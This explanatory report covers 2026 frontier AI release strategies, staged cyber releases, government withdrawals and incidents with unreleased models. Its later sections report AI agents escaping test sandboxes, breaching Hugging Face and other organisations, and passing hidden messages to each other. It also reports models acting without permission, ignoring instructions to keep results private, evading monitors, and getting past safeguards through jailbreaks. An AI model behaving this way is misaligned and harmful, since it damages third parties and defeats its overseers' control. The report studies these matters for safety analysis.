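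A newer idea is for companies to keep their best models for internal use and give outsiders access only through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported that some people see this as a solution if the models become too dangerous to release. This approach would reduce harmful requests, since a product for proving theorems needn't answer questions about viruses. Anthropic already does something milder with Fable 5, which passes requests on risky topics to a weaker model.

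But the model behind a mathematics product could be as broad as any other, and people would try to get it to do other things. Restricting customers also doesn't limit the company's own use of the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". So far this is a proposal, and its supporters would need to show that the restrictions can withstand skilled attackers.

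### The safety case for general models

Breadth arguably also makes models safer. A rule against editing photos without consent is useful only if the model can identify when it applies. A simple image editor might recognise a photo and the words "purple bikini", but a general model can also infer that the woman is a friend's sister who never gave permission. ChatGPT and Llama refused requests like this and explained why.

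But Grok is also a general model, and it kept making sexualised pictures of a man after a reporter told it that the man had seen the earlier ones and was crying. A model's broad understanding does little for safety if its developer hasn't trained it to act on that understanding.

OpenAI has tested part of the argument. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to recall the company's safety rules and reason about them before answering. These models resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. This is good evidence for teaching models to reason about rules, but the researchers didn't compare broad models with narrow ones. Larger open-weight models did better in Nakao and Takemoto's hospital robot tests, but that doesn't settle whether breadth improves safety either, because a larger model doesn't necessarily cover more subjects or media.

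General models can also help people check other models' output. AI Forensics used Gemini to estimate the ages of people in Grok's images, which would have taken much longer by hand. General models are less good at detecting fakes. In a NewsGuard test of videos made with Sora, Grok failed to identify 95% as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*.

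*MOZAIC* (2026) tested newer models on clips with faked video or sound. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini models reached about 69% on clips from one generator. On real videos with a converted voice, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 51.7%. The open models were within four points of chance in 36 of 40 combinations of model and generator. A developer that adds voice cloning can't assume that a general model will detect the cloned voices.

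Research on fine-tuning raises a different problem for narrow strategies. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, sometimes giving malicious advice or writing that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave answers like these about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

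The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The apparent intent behind the code seems to matter. OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred good examples could reverse this kind of damage.

GPT-4o was a general model before and after the extra training, and most companies that specialise a model don't train it on hidden sabotage, so the experiment doesn't show that narrow models are more dangerous than general ones. But flawed examples can get into any training set, so a company that turns a general model into a coding or medical product should also test how it behaves on subjects unrelated to that product.

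## Delaying, restricting and withdrawing models

A developer that has built a broad and capable model can still choose who gets it first. In cybersecurity, a staged release gives the model to maintainers of important software before the public gets it, so that they can use it to find and fix security flaws. Attackers have only older models until the public release, and by then many of the flaws the new model could have found have been fixed.

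The software industry already delays publishing individual flaws. A researcher who finds one usually waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch (a repair that users install) becomes available, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The delay helps only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI undermines this system, because AI agents can cheaply rediscover a flaw and attackers can now turn a published patch into a working attack within hours. Defenders may therefore need early access to the AI model as well as early notice of the flaw.

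### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began a staged release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. The project had 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*.

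By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, were much slower. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. It expected many more patches within the 90-day window, but some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

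After almost five months, few fixes had been recorded. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421, still under 2%. The ledger must leave out many repairs that partners made to their own products, since Mozilla alone reported 271. Many of the findings also matter less than the totals suggest. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

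In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims, and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Some independent evidence supports Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. However, those simulations test attacking rather than finding flaws, and Mozilla's comparison involved two different versions of Firefox.

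Some people may also have got around the restriction. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), members of a Discord group reached the model by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming conventions and using a contractor's access.

Anthropic also used the delay to build safeguards. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model of this kind publicly. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5. In the month before the launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, and an outside bug bounty had run for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. However, the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

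### How long a head start should last

Landolt and colleagues used game theory to estimate how long defenders should have a model to themselves. The players are an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and chooses how many weeks to keep the new model from the attacker. It can choose any number from zero, which is an ordinary public release, to 48, or it can withhold the model from both sides. The defender and the attacker then race each other over the same flaws.

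The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it). After the patch ships, the attacker can instead work backwards from the patch to an exploit. Each player attempts one step on one flaw per week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. An attacker with a working exploit can attack every week, but does less damage as more users install the patch. Full installation takes nine weeks, a figure based on the software industry's average repair time of about 63 days.

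Damage is a gain for the attacker and an equal loss for the defender. The lab's payoff is

U = u − c × ℓ

Here u is the defender's welfare, a negative number that combines the damage with a small penalty for each action the defender takes. The lab keeps the model from the attacker for ℓ weeks and loses c for each of those weeks. A longer head start protects the defender better but increases the lab's losses, so the best length is usually between zero and the maximum.

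A simple calculation shows why the gap between the two sides matters more than how good their models are. If a step has a probability κ of succeeding each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and then a 26% chance per week of writing the exploit, which takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. Doing the same sum for both players, and allowing the defender a week to ship the patch, gives these averages for a single flaw:

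| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both players get the better model, both become faster, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to about three. When only the defender gets it, the defender finishes 1.5 weeks ahead.

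The full game gives a similar result. When both sides upgraded from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare hardly changed (from −13.79 to −13.22). When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare improved to −9.47 and the attack frequency fell to 0.26.

For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start depends on how many flaws the players are racing over. With one flaw, the median best head start was 12 weeks, which averted 23% of attacks compared with an immediate public release. With two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks and reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

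These lengths are very rough. The success rates come from five AI personas, all running on GPT-5.1, that estimated from benchmark results how likely each step was to succeed. Landolt and colleagues varied those estimates and found that some head start was best in 95% of their trials for this transition, but the personas could all be wrong in the same direction. The researchers also had no public data on what a week's delay costs a lab, so they chose a value, and a higher cost makes the best head start shorter. The game has only one lab, so the attacker can't get an equally good model from a rival.

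The general result is more convincing than the exact number of weeks. In the game, the speed of writing and testing patches influenced the outcome most, and Glasswing ran into the same bottleneck.

If Anthropic's head start ended with the release of Fable 5, it lasted nine weeks, which is shorter than either estimate. But Fable 5 has safeguards that block most help with cyberattacks, and the game doesn't include the option of releasing a model with such safeguards. If the safeguards hold, attackers still don't have the full abilities of Mythos Preview, and the head start has continued in cybersecurity, where it matters.

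### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June and restored it 19 days later, on 1 July. Mythos 5, the version for approved defenders that has fewer safeguards, went offline at the same time.

The US government's directive to suspend access reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it gave no specific details of the security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls for such a purpose.

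The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

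If that is right, the withdrawal did little to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a lot at stake in the dispute, but other researchers who had the report could repeat the comparison.

The withdrawal led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same work.

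The order withdrawing Mythos 5 was meant to keep a cyber-capable model away from attackers, but it also took the model from defenders who were using it to repair software. Some American organisations got it back two weeks later, after the government approved their access on 26 June. Partners elsewhere had to wait longer.

### Government review and the June dispute

The US government's review of new models before release is voluntary. Anthropic worked with officials on the approach behind a presidential order of 2 June on AI innovation and security. After the Fable dispute, it promised to give the government earlier access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. Officials could then run their own tests before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic also promised to report serious jailbreaks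 quickly and to set aside computing power for government testing.

An early review doesn't guarantee that the government will accept the release. Officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the government still ordered the restrictions three days after the release. The severity scale could help, since the two sides had no agreed way to judge whether the Amazon technique was serious enough to justify a recall.

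Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials wanted OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. OpenAI chose a staged release, and GPT-5.6 Sol became its public flagship on 9 July. The request was not an order, but the government had just forced a competitor's model offline, so OpenAI may have felt pressure to comply.

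The delays divided people who usually support the AI industry. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undermine the country's strategy for beating its rivals. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." The investor Paul Kedrosky expected delays to lower the value of AI companies. Others worried less about government involvement than about its unpredictability. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that it's hard to build "when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

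Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear and fair rules. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, pointed out that fixed rules have a weakness, because companies could tune their models to do well on whatever tests the rules used.

The more serious objection is that rivals catch up. Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. If attackers can use an equally good Chinese model, delaying an American one doesn't keep them a generation behind and may leave defenders worse off. Anthropic itself had predicted in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

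But this is a reason to give defenders access quickly, not everyone at once. The calculation for a single flaw suggests that even a short period when only defenders have the better model can help, if they use it to ship patches. The calculation gives much less support to a delay that affects defenders and attackers alike, as the withdrawal of Mythos 5 did.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

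By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In one test by experts, the model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a particular file. In another evaluation it used two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI then began disclosing to the software's maintainers.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and paused some training after the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model's development over cyber concerns. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April but did not announce a slowdown in its development.

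The delay gave OpenAI time to isolate the model more strictly during development, monitor its reasoning and actions, and make further attempts to break its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports large improvements in the model's own behaviour. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried 56% of the time to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did.

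Not all of this improvement can be due to the delay. OpenAI also credits earlier work on the pretraining data.

A model with a refusal rate of 91.5% is also still vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried five times would get past the refusals about 36% of the time, compared with about 93% for Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why OpenAI needs its other safeguards, which can catch what the model doesn't refuse.

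OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers. OpenAI called Astra its best-aligned model to date. That claim and the institute's result can both be true, because the tests measured different behaviour, but the result makes OpenAI's general claim less convincing.

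OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with limits on its strongest cyber abilities. It opened advanced security work first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, the public version would review and patch code but would not write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI also offered $1 billion in credits to defenders such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, with priority for the United States.

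OpenAI's staged release relied much less on giving defenders a head start than Anthropic's did. Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got a model of the same class. Approved businesses had Astra for only days before ordinary subscribers were due to get it. OpenAI was counting on its safeguards to keep attackers from using the model's full abilities. If someone broke those safeguards in the first week, defenders would have had very little time to repair anything.

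### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users accurately what it had done. In tests it sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

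Jain described a trade-off between these faults and "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when work gets difficult. When an agent doesn't have permission to open a file it needs, a lazy one stops even if the user could easily have granted permission, while a persistent one may look for a way around the restriction. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but worse at respecting limits.

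OpenAI appears to have kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o update to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Blocking the launch probably cost it less than cancelling a new generation of models would have, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks.

Holding the model back prevented harm to customers, but it isn't clear how much. Two academics commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to keeping a car with unreliable brakes off the road, but added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision and called for independent oversight, so that such choices don't depend on a company's voluntary process. Without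 published scores and a stated pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would make the same decision about a model that mattered more to its business.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep improving the underlying model. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that OpenAI hadn't said whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

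### Unequal access and blocked work

Staged release gives an advantage to whoever the developer chooses. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly large American technology companies, which already had strong security teams. A small hospital or a foreign water utility may run software that matters just as much to the people who depend on it. These organisations benefit when a partner repairs software they also use, but they can't use the model to check their own systems.

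Giving more organisations access also makes leaks more likely. If each had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 500.

Public models can help organisations left out of a restricted release. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. So a developer may help neglected organisations more by paying people to write and test patches than by giving those organisations a stronger model.

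The safeguards that make a public release possible also get in the way of legitimate work. Fable 5's safeguards rarely stepped in on average, but how often they did varied widely between users. At launch the model passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so a biologist might have run into the safeguards every day while a novelist never noticed them. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop.

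Some blocking of harmless requests is hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99 of them but blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, roughly 100 for every malicious one. Anthropic accepted many such mistakes to release Fable 5 sooner, and reduced them in later versions.

Developers can also check who a user is and remove some safeguards for people with a good reason to use the model's full abilities. Anthropic planned to do this for a small number of biology researchers, and Daybreak does it for security teams. But these users have to apply and wait for approval, and those without a well-known employer may find it harder to prove they are defenders.

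## Incidents with models that had not been released

Delaying a release keeps a model away from customers, but the developer usually continues to train, test and use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing before public release is therefore not enough. Companies test cars and toys before selling them because the main danger is to the buyer, but an AI model that can act on a computer network can do damage before it is sold. According to Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the problem to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

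### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. AI agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (which process users' datasets), obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

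Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had become public on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. The version in the test lacked the public version's safeguards, which OpenAI says would have detected the activity as unsafe. For those few days, the public arguably had a safer version of the model than OpenAI's testers did. Releasing Sol later wouldn't have prevented the breach.

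Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but it didn't know which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the breach ended. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had also used exposed credentials for accounts on four other services, and that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

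OpenAI disclosed the breach quickly once it knew, but it had missed about two months of warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in a shared system for storing software. An OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May, along with internet access that the rules didn't allow. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run where agents were again using the system to communicate, and the staff on call decided not to stop the run. The agents overloaded the system on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to reach the internet.

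OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The staff who handled security incidents hadn't realised how significant the messages were. More time before release helps little if people who see warnings don't pass them on.

Outside investigators later worked at OpenAI for six days and found that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Reading that many messages requires AI tools, and Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the tools in this case "super, super unreliable". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) also reported Chan's view that developers often run models internally without the usual safeguards, so published safety tests may not reflect how the companies use their models.

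### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, three days after it began notifying the organisations. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before disclosure, and Anthropic was unaware of it for nearly all of that time. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

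The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was wrong, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other about the setup. The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale by the time of the review, attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
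- Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved organisations, published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and one belonged to a security company whose credentials Claude then used. The model's reasoning had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that the internet it saw was simulated.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

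Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a letter to Congress, it similarly said they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says it later walked the letter back, according to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a system it had recognised as real. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went to excessive lengths to publish its package, whatever it believed about its surroundings, and plans more training on this. The model needed an email address to open an account on the registry, and it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found a free email provider.

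The newest of the three models behaved best. This may be a sign of progress, but the models faced different situations, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases.

### Slow disclosure

OpenAI's agents breached a portal for Australian Medicare statistics and accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that delivers the country's health and social payments. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. The article doesn't identify the model, so the case is weaker evidence about unreleased models than the Hugging Face breach.

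The remedy depends on when the 84 days began. If they ran from the breach itself, OpenAI may have been unaware of it for most of that time, as Anthropic was with its own cases, and a company can fix that with better monitoring. If they ran from the day OpenAI found out, the agency couldn't check its systems during that time for damage that OpenAI already knew about, and preventing that requires a rule about whom to tell and by when.

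OpenAI was also slow to disclose an incident with the unreleased long-horizon model that it withdrew from staff and later restored with new safeguards. The model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Transformer found that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after publicly celebrating the model's mathematical results without mentioning any misbehaviour.

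Disclosure was faster after an incident on 20 September, when another research model got around network filters during training and contacted a public chatbot. An alert went off within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic kill switch then failed, so training ran for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and disclosed the incident within a week.

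American law does little to speed up disclosure. Under California's SB 53, large developers must report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but they send these reports privately to a state office. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but that changed after companies objected. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted by Transformer, argued that the Hugging Face breach apparently wouldn't count as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

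### Tens of thousands of episodes

On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not public. The incidents included attempts to get past guardrails, escape test environments and take over websites. Mother Jones noted that, according to Axios's sources, most were not known to have caused tangible harm. Many were failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

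A large total doesn't mean that the behaviour is common, because developers run so many tests. If 1.5% of 200,000 runs contain an episode, there will be 3,000 episodes. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape or tamper with its test environment in 1.5% of runs in two adversarial evaluations. For these evaluations, Anthropic had removed the safeguards and set tasks that the model couldn't solve without escaping, so applying that rate to all of a company's runs would greatly exaggerate the problem.

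Anthropic's July review gives a much lower rate, six runs out of 141,006 (about 0.004%), which would mean eight or nine episodes in 200,000 runs. The two rates differ by a factor of about 350 because the higher one covers attempts in tests built to tempt the model, while the lower covers successful access to real organisations. Neither is a general rate of misbehaviour.

The total also depends on what is counted. Anthropic counted its six runs as three incidents. The Hugging Face breach can count as one incident, thousands of misbehaving agents, or the 17,000 recorded events that Hugging Face reconstructed. A figure of "tens of thousands" could therefore describe very different amounts of harm.

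Incident rates are better for comparing models, but the number of incidents matters to the people they affect. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 tried to get around boundaries about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. If the company ran ten times as many sessions with Opus 5.5, it would still see about 50% more attempts. To keep incidents from increasing, a company that trains models faster or uses them more heavily needs to cut its incident rate by at least the same factor as its number of runs grows, even if it releases nothing.

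Some experts told Axios that future disclosures should be less severe, since simple fixes would have prevented parts of these episodes. One such fix, checking whether a test environment can reach the internet, would have helped Anthropic. Others doubted that companies could anticipate every way a model might go wrong. OpenAI's experience supports that doubt, since its agents found a new way out the day after tests resumed. Google also confirmed that its Gemini models hacked three companies earlier in the year.

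### Measuring the release gap

A company's incidents are weak evidence of how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models. METR found three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

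METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years' worth of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. It was less certain about late 2025, when other causes probably mattered a lot.

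The internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump with no change in the underlying rate of progress. But someone looking only at public models could reach that conclusion, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A release gap can therefore mislead people about how fast AI is advancing, as well as how capable it already is. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

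Jacob Brinton used METR's assessment to estimate Anthropic's release gap at about five points on a capability index. That is close to the difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, so it amounts to roughly one substantial upgrade. Dividing the gap by the rate of progress converts it into time:

gap in years = gap in points ÷ points gained per year

As progress speeds up, the same gap in points can give outsiders much less time to prepare. The best public models gained 14 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026, and at that rate a gain of five points takes a little over four months. At nearly twice that rate, it would take just over two months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of 90%, to April 2024. At the slower rate before then, five points would have taken about eight months.

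These conversions are rough, partly because METR used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. The gap also changes with every release, and it may have shrunk when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published its findings.

A difference in test scores also doesn't reflect how much computing power a company can give its own models. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimated that companies have roughly a 10,000-fold advantage over ordinary users. Even if a model were released without delay, its developer could get far more out of it than customers could.

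METR's evidence is hard for others to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this drawback but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable ground for hiding methods but a weaker one for hiding the size of the gap, since rivals would learn little from it about how to close the gap.

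### Model 2

Most release gaps close when the company releases the stronger model or a successor, but Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company regards it as one of many exploratory versions trained during normal research. But staff use it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, long tasks and generating data. Anthropic noted a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

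In the same risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in capability. So staff were relying heavily on a model whose abilities were harder for the company to measure than those of earlier models, with no upcoming public launch to prompt outsiders to examine it.

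Model 2 could also affect people who never use it. A model that writes code or generates data for research can pass its faults on to later models, some of which will be released to the public. A capable model could sabotage research by altering a few numbers or leaving out an inconvenient result, and Transformer reports that many industry insiders worry about this more than about dramatic escapes. There is no evidence that Model 2 has sabotaged research, but such sabotage would be very hard to detect.

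### Should companies keep their best models to themselves?

In November 2026 Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, but there are too many sources to dismiss as a few unhappy people.

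One fear is that reinforcement learning can teach more capable models better ways to cheat. Another is that models increasingly reach conclusions without writing out their reasoning, or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Both problems begin in training, so withholding the finished model doesn't solve them.

Mills's sources described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones, which sounds like a gap of more than five points. The accounts may still be compatible, because METR's data ended in October and covered only Anthropic, and an index can miss important abilities. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

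That proof is also an argument for keeping top models internal, since the public got the result without access to the model. Outsiders can't jailbreak a model they can't access, and the company can switch it off without disrupting service to customers. Internal-only use is therefore a strong protection if the main danger is misuse by the public.

Keeping a model unreleased protects much less against the model's own mistakes or against the company's staff. Researchers often work with versions that have no guardrails, and a malicious employee could use one for a cyberattack or help a foreign government steal the weights. Internal-only use also leaves a few companies with abilities that nobody else has, and gives outsiders fewer chances to find faults. Anthropic says an unreleased model is not automatically safe. It told Mills that its responsibility begins during training and includes its staff's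 use of a model, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

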